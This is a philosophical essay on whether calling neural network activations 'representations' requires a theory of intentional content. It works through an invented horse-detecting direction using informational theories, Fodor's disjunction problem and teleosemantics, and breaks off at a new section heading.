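# Does calling neural activations representations require a theory of intentional content?

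## What is claimed when an activation is said to represent something

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. No programmer decides what they will stand for. A training procedure adjusts the network's connections over many examples to improve the outputs, without specifying what the activations should be. Interpretability researchers then study the activations to explain how the network arrives at its answers, and they often write that a pattern of activations "represents" something, such as horses, Paris, or the truth of a sentence.

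Philosophers would call this a claim about intentionality, the property of being about something, which is unrelated to intending to act. A thought about Paris and a map of Paris both have this property, but a pebble doesn't. What a thing is about is its content, and a theory of content explains why a state has one content rather than another. Philosophers have developed several such theories over the past few decades but haven't agreed on any of them. If interpretability research needs one, many published findings depend on an unresolved dispute in the philosophy of mind. If it doesn't, those findings must mean something that a person can state and check without settling the dispute, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

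### A direction for horses

Suppose that an image model names the animal in a photograph, and that one of its layers has 1,000 units. Each photograph then produces 1,000 activations, which define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A direction φ in this space assigns a fixed weight to each unit. A photograph x with activations h(x) gets a score, written φᵀh(x), which is the sum of its activations after each is multiplied by its unit's weight. Researchers find a direction on which photographs of horses score high and nearly all others score low. The exceptions are some photographs of cows at night, which score as high as those of horses.

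The example is invented, but researchers often look for directions like this one. Many of them work from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that directions are the basic units of representation in a network. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a formal version for language models, in which each concept Cᵢ has its own vector cᵢ and the activations are the sum h = c₁ + … + cₙ. If the same held for an image model, a photograph of a horse in snow would produce roughly the sum of a horse vector, a snow vector and vectors for whatever else is in the picture. The hypothesis is still a working assumption, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists it among those that lack rigorous proof.

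One way to find the horse direction is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the activations. They label thousands of photographs "horse" or "no horse", record the activations for each, fit the classifier, and test it on photographs not used in training. A linear probe can find only properties that lie along a direction. A more powerful probe can find others, but Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, warn that it may memorise the answers, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network. They also point out that probing relies on a strong assumption, that a network represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict that property from its activations. If horses in the photographs usually stand on grass, a probe for grass may do nearly as well on the same activations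 as a probe for horses.

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't require a list of properties beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at which inputs score highest on each direction and give it a label, such as "horse". They also choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger one may replace a single direction with several finer ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers have no principled way to choose between the coarser and the finer set.

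Neither tool shows that the rest of the network does anything with the direction. To test that, researchers use interventions, in which they deliberately change an activation to see what changes downstream. They can remove the component along φ (ablation), add a multiple of φ to the activations (steering), or copy activations from one run into another (patching). If the model stops answering "horse" when they remove the component, and answers "horse" to a photograph of a teapot when they add it, then φ plays a causal part in naming horses.

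### Vehicle and content

Summarising all this by writing that the network has a horse feature would be ambiguous, because "feature" has two meanings. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams collects examples from two well-known interpretability papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "Features are connected by weights", which makes features parts of a network, but in the same paper they described neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", which makes them parts of a dog. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly used the word for things in the world, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, and occasionally for the neurons or directions that respond to them.

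Williams's remedy is an existing distinction in philosophy of mind between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is the object, property, relation or proposition that it represents. On a street map, the printed lines are vehicles and the streets are content. In the horse example, the vehicle is the direction φ, or more exactly a high score along it, and the content is presumably horses. The two have almost no properties in common. Unlike a horse, the vehicle is in a particular layer of the network, and researchers can double it or delete it. With this distinction, a researcher can ask where in the network the vehicles are and whether they line up with single neurons, and can ask separately whether the content is horses or only horse-like outlines. An experiment that answers one of these questions may not answer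 the other.

Despite the advice, the word "feature" is still ambiguous in recent papers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists "features, circuits, and learned algorithms" as the internal mechanisms of a network, which makes a feature a vehicle. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) states that "a feature might not have a single representation", which makes sense only if a feature is a content that several vehicles could share.

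"Representation" is ambiguous too, and here the ambiguity matters more. In its loose machine-learning sense, it covers any internal state of a network. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, uses it this way when he describes a probe as predicting a property "from a model's representations", meaning that the probe takes activations as input. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) is only slightly stricter, defining representations as transformed versions of the input that capture information useful for later tasks. In this sense the 1,000 numbers for a photograph of a teapot are a representation of the photograph, whatever φ means, if anything. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls this a "thinner" use and contrasts it with the one in cognitive science, where the fact that a state represents something is supposed to explain how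 the system performs a task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks the loose sense no longer picks out a useful kind of thing, and quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that it counts every causal step between input and output as a representation.

The loose sense is probably not a mistake, as long as nobody shifts from it to the other sense. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a case where Landau and Keren think this shift has happened. Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that as models get larger and better, inputs that produce similar activations in one model increasingly do so in others. The measurement compares patterns of activation and requires only the loose sense. From this result, Huh and colleagues drew the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge because they come to represent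 one underlying reality. That hypothesis is a claim about content, and a match between two sets of activations does not establish what either set is about, since two copies of the horse model would match perfectly, including in their responses to cows.

### What it represents, and what makes it represent that

We can ask what φ represents, and we can ask what makes φ represent that. An answer to the first question would be a label, such as horses, large animals with long faces, or the kind of photographs people caption "horse". An answer to the second would be a general fact about states like φ, such as what they correlate with, what training selected them for, what they do downstream, how they relate to other directions, or how people read them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this second question by asking what makes a thought about horses a thought about them and not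 about sheep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* divides it into what gives a state any content at all and what gives it the particular content it has.

People often label things well without a general account of what makes the labels correct. Goldsmiths could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, because their tests mostly agreed with one another. Interpretability researchers might be in the same position when they label φ "horse". But although "horse" fits the behaviour of φ well, "horse or cow at night" fits it better. Philosophers call the difficulty of justifying the simpler label the disjunction problem. When a goldsmith's tests conflicted, chemistry could eventually settle the matter. To choose between the two labels, a researcher would seem to need a similarly general fact, of the kind a theory of content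 supplies, unless nothing she wants to do depends on the choice.

She could write that φ represents horses with any of three levels of philosophical commitment. She could adopt a full theory of content and use it to decide what evidence to gather and what to say about the cows. She could accept only some conditions that most theories share, for instance that φ carries information about horses and that the network uses this information, and take no position on the rest of the dispute. Or she could accept no conditions on content and use "represents" as a convenient way to report something else, such as the results of her probes and interventions.

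Landau and Keren hold that engineering needs no theory but that bolder claims, such as the Platonic one, need an account of what fixes content. Harding turns conditions that philosophers widely endorse into tests, without choosing between the theories. Yetman likewise proposes four conditions that together suffice for representation, while staying neutral on whether language models represent the world or only text. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan treats representational talk as a useful device and holds that calling a state a representation presupposes no special relation between the state and what it is about. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, stress that on this view the vehicles are real but their content depends on practical purposes. A more sceptical answer is the one John Searle gave for computers in general, that whatever meaning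 their symbols have comes from the people who program and use them. Realists reply that content "is not simply derived from our own interpretive activities", a tenet that Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, quotes as under challenge from Egan.

Searle's answer is itself a theory of where content comes from, and it implies that the network has no content of its own.

### Why error is the usual test

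Saying that an activation has content implies a standard of correctness, which saying that it correlates with something does not. Suppose "φ represents horses" meant only that scores on φ tend to go up when there is a horse. A high score on a photograph of a cow at night would then just lower the correlation a little. If a high score instead has the content "horse", the photograph puts the network into a state that means "horse" when there is no horse, and the state is wrong. This is misrepresentation, in which a vehicle has a content that does not fit the situation. Philosophers often ask whether a supposed representation could misrepresent because this tests whether it has content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this to the "normative" character of content: whether a belief is true or false depends on what its content is.

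Some notions of information rule out error. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that for the philosopher Fred Dretske carrying information is factive, meaning that a state carries the information that there is a horse only if there is one. If representing were nothing more than this, no state could misrepresent. Looser, statistical notions allow φ to carry information about horses even if it sometimes scores high when there is only a cow, but they don't by themselves make that high score an error.

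Harding's more practical reason for caring about misrepresentation is that people want to explain why models fail. In her toy example, a language model that sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. This may be false, but it is the kind of explanation people look for, and it refers to an internal state with the wrong content for this sentence. Someone who speaks only of correlations can report that the model's activations for "waltzes" resemble its activations for verbs, but can't say that the resemblance is an error.

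Yetman rejects the requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent. A map of Toronto with correct highways and wrong side streets serves a driver well if she stays on the highways, and a correct map leads her astray every time if she holds it upside down. So the accuracy of a representation doesn't determine whether someone uses it successfully. That seems right, and it counts against using failure as a simple sign of misrepresentation. It is less clear that the example shows content without the possibility of error, since the side streets on Yetman's map are wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) also has no separate condition on misrepresentation, but it requires belief-like states to be accurate, and accuracy is already a standard that a state can fail to meet.

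It is harder to show that a given case is an error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network whose task involves judging whether two items are the same. The network almost always behaves as if it were running a simple algorithm with an internal variable for "same", but for one pair of different items it enters the state it normally enters for matching items and gives the wrong answer. This is misrepresentation if the variable means "same". But a second algorithm, identical except for an added exception for that pair, matches the network exactly. Under this algorithm, the variable never meant quite "same", and the network made no internal error. Similarly, the label "horse or cow at night" fits the horse direction exactly, so anyone who counts the cow as a mistake needs a reason to prefer a label that fits slightly worse. The paper suggests two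 possible reasons. The larger system might itself treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler algorithm might better predict what the network will do with new inputs.

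## How informational theories get content from correlation

Smoke indicates fire, and a stump's rings indicate the tree's age, whether or not anybody looks at them. Informational theories of content start from such cases and hold that a state of a brain or a machine is about something because it depends on that thing in a regular way. On these theories, φ would represent horses because its activity depends on horses. This is the theory of content closest to what interpretability researchers already do, since a probe measures this kind of dependence. But φ's activity also depends on cows at night, which is a problem for the claim that it represents horses.

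### Dretske's definition

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the theory its best-known form in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske 1983) restates the central definition, on which a signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and lower without it. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading makes that certain.

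Suppose a researcher runs the image model on 10,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show horses and 100 show cows at night. She counts φ as active when the score passes a threshold, and finds it active for 950 of the horses, 90 of the night cows and nothing else. Given that φ is active, the probability of a horse is 950/1,040, or about 0.91. By Dretske's definition, φ does not carry the information that there is a horse, but it does carry the information that there is a horse or a cow at night, because the probability of that is 1.

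Dretske rejected a threshold below 1, such as 0.9. A signal could then carry the information that an animal is a horse and the information that it is brown, but not the information that it is a brown horse, because the probability of both together might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain. If one layer indicates a horse with probability 0.91, and the next indicates the state of the first with probability 0.91, the second may indicate the horse with a probability of only about 0.83, although each link meets the threshold. Finally, information would lose its connection with knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, even though the probability that it is red is above 0.9.

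In *Probability and information*, Suppes considered the requirement of certainty a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that other theorists require only that a state raise the probability of what it carries information about. By this looser definition, φ carries information about horses, since it raises their probability from 0.10 to 0.91, but also about cows at night, since it raises theirs from 0.01 to about 0.09.

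Dretske can also get to certainty by holding some background conditions fixed when he calculates the probabilities. He does this because no instrument works under all conditions, since a spring may weaken or a wire change its resistance. He calls the fixed conditions channel conditions. If daylight is one of them, the cows photographed at night are excluded and φ is active only for horses. Dretske concedes that what counts as a channel condition is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. This does little harm with a fuel gauge, because people mostly agree on what to take for granted, but choosing between the two labels for φ means deciding whether to exclude the night photographs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Even if a state means one thing under good conditions, someone could hold that it means something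 else under bad ones, so that φ means "horse" by day and "horse or cow" by night.

Dretske also requires the dependence to be lawful, which is stricter than requiring a correlation in a dataset. A thermometer carries information about its own room but not about a neighbour's room that happens to be at the same temperature, because its reading doesn't depend on the neighbour's room. Similarly, suppose all 1,000 horses came from one stud farm, and no other photograph showed an animal from that farm. A probe for animals from the farm would then do exactly as well on these images as a probe for horses. But if φ also responds to horses from elsewhere, it depends on horses and not on the farm, which a researcher can test with new photographs.

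That still leaves many contents. Whatever carries the information that something is a horse also carries the information that it is a mammal, and that it is a horse or a teapot. Dretske accepts this for information but not for belief. As Robert Cummins explains in *Covariance II*, Dretske takes the meaning of a cognitive state to be the most specific information it carries, the piece that no other piece includes. For φ, this rules out "mammal" and "horse or teapot", but it doesn't make "horse" the meaning, because φ never carried the information that something is a horse.

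### Counting the bits

Machine-learning researchers usually measure dependence by degree. The standard measure is mutual information, which comes from the mathematical theory of communication that Dretske also drew on. Let R be the state of φ, active or inactive, and let Z be a property of the photograph, such as whether it shows a horse. The entropy H(R) is the uncertainty about R in bits. If φ is active with probability p, then H(R) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when p is a half and 0 when the state is certain. H(R|Z) is the uncertainty about R that remains, on average, once one knows Z. Mutual information is the difference between them:

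I(R;Z) = H(R) − H(R|Z)

Since φ is active for 1,040 of the 10,000 images, H(R) is about 0.48 bits. φ is active for 95% of the horse images and 1% of the others, so the remaining uncertainty about R is 0.29 bits for horses and 0.08 bits for other images. Horses make up a tenth of the images, so the weighted average is about 0.10 bits. Subtracting that from H(R) gives about 0.38 bits of information about "horse". If Z is instead "horse or cow at night", φ is active for 1,040 of the 1,100 images that fit and for none of the rest. The average remaining uncertainty is then about 0.03 bits, so φ carries about 0.45 bits.

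The measure is symmetric, so it also equals H(Z) − H(Z|R), the amount by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the property. A probe is an informational test because it can be used to estimate this amount. Its usual training loss, cross-entropy, measures how much uncertainty about Z its predictions leave. Subtracting the loss on new examples from H(Z) normally underestimates the mutual information, since a better probe might leave less uncertainty. Belinkov describes probing in these terms. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses probes to argue that language models satisfy informational theories. Its main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their probes used its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

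None of this yet selects a content for φ. The obvious rule is to choose the property about which φ carries the most information.

| Label for φ | Images that fit | Information in φ | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1,000 | 0.38 bits | 90 | 50 |
| Horse or cow at night | 1,100 | 0.45 bits | 0 | 60 |
| Whatever activates φ | 1,040 | 0.48 bits | 0 | 0 |

Under this rule, the disjunction scores higher than "horse", so the 90 cows no longer count as errors. Adjusting for how often each property occurs doesn't change this, because φ removes about 81% of the uncertainty about "horse" and 90% of the uncertainty about "horse or cow at night". The label "whatever activates φ" scores higher still, with all 0.48 bits, and under that label φ can never be wrong.

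Dretske would not have used the measure like this. He points out that one can average how much information a set of messages carries, but not what the messages are about. Some differences that matter for content also leave the number of bits unchanged. A direction that was active for every photograph φ ignores, and inactive for every photograph φ responds to, would carry as many bits about horses as φ does. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person whose prism glasses flip the image, so she reaches left for things on her right. Her visual states still carry as much information about where things are as anyone's.

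### Fodor's disjunction problem

Fodor called the problem with the cows the disjunction problem. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he begins with the crude causal theory, on which a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it to occur. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a horse-like cow for a horse, so that a cow causes her horse symbol. On the crude theory, her symbol then means "horse or cow", and she has applied it correctly. The same argument works for any mistake. Replying that cows rarely cause the symbol doesn't help, because, as Cummins points out in *Covariance II*, one can always add detail to the circumstances until the cause is reliable. For φ, that detail is "at night".

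The crude theory has a second problem, which Fodor thought was deeper. Not every cat makes someone think of a cat, and similarly, φ is inactive for 50 of the 1,000 horses. If φ's content includes only the horses that activate it, then φ means something narrower than "horse", perhaps "horse not seen from behind". If φ's content includes all horses, a defender of the theory has to say that the other 50 would have activated φ under suitable conditions, and has to specify those conditions without assuming that φ means "horse".

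A theory also has to set aside some causes that involve no mistake. Thinking about horses, for example, may lead someone to think about cows. In a language model, a direction for horses might be active for the word "saddle", or for a question about which animal neighs. Few people would call this an error or conclude that the direction means "horse or saddle". Fodor took such cases to show that a theory can't just rely on ideal conditions in which a symbol has only one kind of cause, because in ordinary thinking a symbol has many kinds of cause even when nothing is going wrong.

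### What the input already contains

Mutual information has a further drawback for anyone who wants to find where in a network something is represented. A layer computes its activations from the photograph by a fixed rule, so anyone who has the photograph can work out the activations. It follows that the activations can't contain information about horses that the photograph lacks. If X is the photograph and h(X) the activations, then for any property Z

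I(h(X);Z) ≤ I(X;Z)

By the data processing inequality, a layer's activations can't have more information about horses than the raw pixels do. If no two photographs produce the same activations, the layer has exactly as much. In Othello-GPT, the list of moves determines the board, so the input already has all the information about the board that a probe could find in the activations.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give a more extreme example in *Conditional probing*. A function that assigns a different whole number to every sentence has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as the activations of BERT, a language model, but nobody would use the numbers to study grammar. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Pimentel and colleagues had concluded from the inequality that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues instead conclude that probing shouldn't aim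 to estimate mutual information.

Their alternative is a theory of usable information that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but someone without the key would have to do an enormous amount of work to get it out. Usable information takes account of this by limiting what the decoder can do. One first chooses a class V of decoders, such as linear ones. Each decoder f in V turns an activation r into a probability for every possible value z of the property, and the uncertainty that remains is that of the best decoder in the class:

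H_V(Z|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[r](z)]

Usable information is I_V(R→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|R), where V is the set of allowed decoders. If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear decoders, a later layer can have more usable information than the input, because the network has put the information into a form that a linear decoder can read. In a biological example from Baker and colleagues, the signals leaving the retina contain information about which object someone is looking at, but a linear decoder can extract it only after further processing.

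This singles out a layer by adding an assumption about whatever reads the state. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the activations relate to the property, and they avoid saying which V is correct. There is some reason to choose linear decoders for a neural network, since the next layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the activations. But the rest of the network isn't a classifier trained on horse labels, and it may not use what a probe can decode. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily decoded form, although texture doesn't help the rat find the food. Usable information depends on a reader, whereas information in Dretske's sense does not. To show that the network is that reader, and not just her probe, a researcher needs interventions.

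Even a well-chosen V doesn't solve the problem of the cows. A linear decoder can do everything with a single on–off signal that any other decoder can, so the figures of 0.38 and 0.45 bits don't change.

Comparisons between layers also depend on what the researcher assumes is already available. Hewitt and colleagues probed ELMo, an early language model, for the parts of speech of words. They first compared each layer with the input word vectors, which don't depend on context. Layer 1 had 0.20 bits more usable information than the word vectors, and layer 2 had 0.16 more. They then gave the probe the word vectors together with the layer, so the layer had to supply only what the word vectors lacked. The figures became 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the difference between the layers. In RoBERTa, another language model, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in later layers, but only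 the part already available from the word vectors was fading.

### Controls for probes

Belinkov describes a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to detect probes that memorise the answers. They kept the activations but replaced the real labels with random ones, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity. Non-linear probes could be very accurate but tended to have low selectivity, which suggests that much of their accuracy came from memorisation. The method suits properties of words, because a probe can memorise a label for each word. Belinkov thinks it is less clear how to extend the method to whole sentences.

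Several groups ran a different control, training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probes still recovered a good deal of information. The data processing inequality makes this less surprising, since a random layer can scramble an input without destroying the information in it. But the result is awkward for anyone who thinks that carrying information is enough for content, because an untrained network would then represent horses, along with every other property a probe could find in it. Researchers can avoid this in practice by counting only the information that a trained network has beyond a random one. This method is sensible, but it already assumes that content depends on training.

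Training doesn't guarantee that the information has any purpose, either. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Similarly, a probe might be able to detect horses from the activations of an image model trained only to distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones.

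These controls guard against crediting a network with what the probe or the input supplied, and any claim based on a probe should pass them. But they don't help to choose between labels, because a probe for "horse" and a probe for "horse or cow at night" could each outperform probes trained on random labels or on a random network.

### Dretske's learning period

Philosophers have tried several ways to separate the causes that fix content from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no general agreement that any of them works. Dretske's approach relies on learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her, until a state in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. From then on, that state means "bird". If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed in order to respond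 to birds, and she has a false belief.

For φ, the learning period would be training. One of Fodor's objections was that nobody can say when a child has finished learning a word. This objection is weaker for a network, since its developers usually stop training at a definite point and do not change its connections afterward.

Cummins's objection in *Covariance II*, that learners often never become perfect, is harder to answer. If the training photographs included cows at night in the same proportion as the 10,000, then even at the end of training the probability of a horse when φ was active would be 0.91, so φ would never have carried the information that there was a horse. Dretske's account works as he intended only if no photograph in the training set could activate φ without showing a horse, and nobody could guarantee that for most real training sets.

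Suppose, then, that training included no cows at night. Fodor asks what would have happened if such a case had come up on the last day of training. A pupil who has learned to recognise dogs, and who mistakes a fox for a dog the day after her training ends, would have made the same mistake the day before. So we could equally well say that she learned "dog or fox". This is a thought experiment for a child, but researchers can carry it out on a network. They can show a cow at night to the copy of the model saved at the end of training, and φ will be active because the connections are those of the finished model.

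An informational theory can't count φ's response as a mistake just because the photograph's label would have been "cow". People choose the labels, and a theory that relies on what they meant by them takes for granted the kind of content it was supposed to explain. The labels also give the correct answers for the model's output, not for φ.

Dretske does have a good answer to the related question of why a child learns the concept of water and not that of oxygen, even though every sample of water she sees contains oxygen. He points out that she doesn't respond to rust or air, which also contain oxygen. A researcher can test φ in the same way. φ is inactive for photographs of dogs and elephants, so it doesn't mean "mammal". But it is active for cows at night, so the same test counts against "horse" and doesn't rule out "horse or cow at night".

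### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution does without a learning period. As the encyclopedia sets it out, a state such as φ means "horse" if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that horses activate φ.
2. If anything else activates φ, it does so only because horses do, and horses do not activate φ because of it.
3. This dependence holds at the present time and is not just a fact about how φ came about.

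On this view, cows at night activate φ because they look like horses, so their activating φ depends on horses activating it, but not the reverse. If horses no longer activated φ, cows at night wouldn't either. But if the model learned to recognise cows at night and they stopped activating φ, horses would still activate it.

The image model seems to show the asymmetry Fodor needs. Further training on night cows would probably stop φ from responding to them but leave its response to horses intact, while removing φ's response to the outline that both animals share would end both responses. Cummins objects that this asymmetry comes from breaking the connection in different places. A horse activates φ in two steps. The horse produces a certain outline in the photograph, and the outline activates φ. If we break the second step, neither animal activates φ. If we break the first step for horses,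 say by covering every horse with a large box, cows at night still activate φ. So to get Fodor's result, we have to break the second step when we test the horses and the first when we test the cows. Cummins admits that he has no decisive reply to someone who writes this difference into the definition, but he doubts that the definition would then explain why the state means what it does.

Boghossian interprets the theory in terms of possible worlds. There must be a possible world in which horses activate φ and nothing else does, and it must be closer to the actual world than any in which something else activates φ and horses don't. For a network, closeness might be measured by the size of the change to its connections, or by the number of training steps needed to make it. These measures could rank worlds differently, and Fodor's conditions don't determine which to use.

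Whether the asymmetry holds also depends on what else is in the layer. The encyclopedia gives the example of a time when no one could tell the minerals jadeite and nephrite apart, and everyone called both jade. Anything that stopped one from causing the thought would have stopped the other, so the dependence ran both ways and the theory could not assign the thought either mineral, or even jade, as its content. φ has the same problem if the layer's 1,000 activations don't distinguish cows at night from horses. If a probe for cows on the same layer can tell them apart, further training could use the difference, and the asymmetry may hold. Probing can therefore help to decide whether φ meets the theory's condition.

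Adams and Aizawa raise an objection that is more damaging for networks than for brains. They point out that a microelectrode could trigger a brain state whether or not dogs could, so the second condition would rarely hold. Few people's brains are stimulated this way, but interpretability researchers routinely steer models, and steering along φ would work just as well in a network where horses had no effect on φ. Read literally, Fodor's theory then gives no content to any direction that a researcher can steer.

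A defender could restrict the theory to causes that reach φ through the input, but the nearest such cause is a pattern of pixels. Horses activate φ only by producing such patterns, while the patterns would activate φ even if a computer had drawn them, so φ seems to mean the patterns and not the horses. Fodor answered this objection for people by arguing that almost any glimpse or sound can make someone think of a cow, given suitable background beliefs, so there is no definite list of patterns for the thought to mean. That answer doesn't work for the image model, because its connections are fixed and a digital photograph has a finite number of possible pixel values, so a definite, though enormous, set of images activates φ.

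The history of φ is probably why its response to cows seems to depend on its response to horses. Training strengthened φ's response to horses because this improved the model's answers, and the response to cows at night came along with it. Fodor's third condition excludes such history because a dog that salivates at a bell does so because it first salivated at food, but its salivation doesn't mean "food". Anyone who appeals to φ's training history therefore has to show which response the training was for, as well as that one grew out of the other.

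## How teleosemantics gets content from training history

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that pumping kept earlier animals alive long enough to have offspring with similar hearts, while the noise made no difference. Teleosemantic theories explain content in the same way. On these theories, a state's content depends on what the state has the function of indicating or guiding, and that function comes from selection, learning or design. φ would represent horses if training shaped it to respond to horses, even if other things now activate it.

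Functions allow for error in four steps:

1. A mechanism has many effects, and one of them explains why mechanisms of its kind persisted. That effect is its function.
2. A mechanism that fails keeps its function, because a failure today doesn't change why earlier mechanisms persisted.
3. Some mechanisms have the function of producing a state when a certain condition holds, so that other mechanisms can act on it.
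4. If such a mechanism produces the state when the condition doesn't hold, it has failed, and the state is a misrepresentation.

Something can have a function that it fails to perform more often than not. The philosopher Ruth Millikan points out that hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, although that is what sperm are for. Teleosemantics therefore avoids one difficulty that informational theories had with φ. On Dretske's 1981 theory, φ could not mean "horse" if the training photographs included cows at night. On a teleosemantic theory it still could, if training kept φ's connections in place because φ responded to horses, and its response to cows was an error that training never removed.

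Steering is also less of a problem for teleosemantics than it was for Fodor. A researcher who adds φ to the activations for a teapot produces the state in a way that played no part in training. The network is then in a state that is for horses when there is no horse, which is ordinary misrepresentation.

### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are mostly flies, but a frog in a laboratory will also snap at pellets. Snapping at a pellet is an error if the state in the frog's visual system means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". The frog's evolutionary history seems to fit both meanings, since its ancestors caught flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Fodor concluded that natural selection can't determine which meaning is correct. Defenders of teleosemantics think it can, but they disagree about which part of the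 history is relevant.

Millikan looks at the consumer of the state, meaning the mechanisms that use it. In the frog, these are the mechanisms that strike and swallow. Their function is to feed the frog, and in the past they did so only when the speck was food. So the state means something like "food here", and it is wrong when the pellet triggers it.

Karen Neander looks at the producer of the representation, here the visual system. It could respond only to size, darkness and movement, so that is what it evolved to respond to. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes her similar view of toads, whose perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies. A toad that snaps at a pellet has therefore seen it correctly, even though it gets no food. It would misrepresent only if its visual system malfunctioned, for instance if a damaged cell fired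 when nothing was there.

The same disagreement arises for φ. Its producer is the part of the network that computes it, and its consumer is the later layers. On Neander's approach, φ's function is probably to respond to a certain outline. A cow at night has that outline, so φ is correct, and any mistake comes later, when the network answers "horse". On Millikan's approach, φ is wrong when it responds to the cow, because during training the later layers used φ to answer "horse", which lowered the loss only when "horse" was the right answer.

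But the answer "horse" lowers the loss only if somebody has labelled the photograph "horse", whereas a fly feeds a frog no matter what anyone calls it. If the labellers had mistaken donkeys for horses, responding to donkeys would have lowered the loss too. A strict follower of Millikan might therefore conclude that φ means "photograph that people label 'horse'".

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary bank whose network, SmartCredit, gives a customer a score of 550. When she asks what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness, the bank refers her to the network's training. The programmers used millions of old cases and rewarded SmartCredit for matching the scores human assessors had given. With other data, the same program might have learned to predict people's politics. The training history explains why 550 isn't a measure of her politics,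 but it leaves open whether the number stands for her creditworthiness or for the score an assessor would have given her.

### Learning and tasks

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske replaced his earlier appeal to a learning period with an account of how learning gives a state a function. Suppose a rat already has an internal state that indicates a certain tone, and pressing a lever brings food only while the tone is sounding. As the rat learns, the state comes to cause pressing because it indicates the tone, and indicating the tone becomes its function. On this account, what the state indicates helps explain what the rat does, since the state would not have come to cause pressing if it had indicated something else.

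The closest match to Dretske's account in machine learning is a reused network. Engineers might take an image model trained to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, freeze its connections, and train only a new output layer to name animals. If one direction in the model's activations already responds to horses, training connects it strongly to the answer "horse" because of that response. In ordinary training, the same updates build the detector and connect it to the output, so at the start there is no horse indicator for learning to recruit. One could say that a weak tendency to respond to horses gains a weak influence on the answer, and that training then strengthens both. This seems a fair extension of Dretske's account, but it relaxes his requirement that the state indicate something before learning puts it to use.

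In his 2018 theory, the philosopher Nicholas Shea calls an outcome a task function if a system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and if natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised it. The system produces such outcomes using internal states that stand in useful relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in an algorithm. The content of a state comes from the relation that explains how the system succeeds. Shea considers such accounts "equally applicable" to deep neural networks.

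If the image model's task is to name the animal in a photograph, this theory favours "horse". φ carries more information about "horse or cow at night", but the model gives the wrong answer for cows at night. φ's correlation with horses explains the model's successes, and adding the cows to the label explains no more of them. But the argument depends on how we describe the task. If the task is to apply the word "horse" to anything with a horse's outline, the model also succeeds with cows at night, and the wider label explains more of its successes.

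### What gradient descent selects

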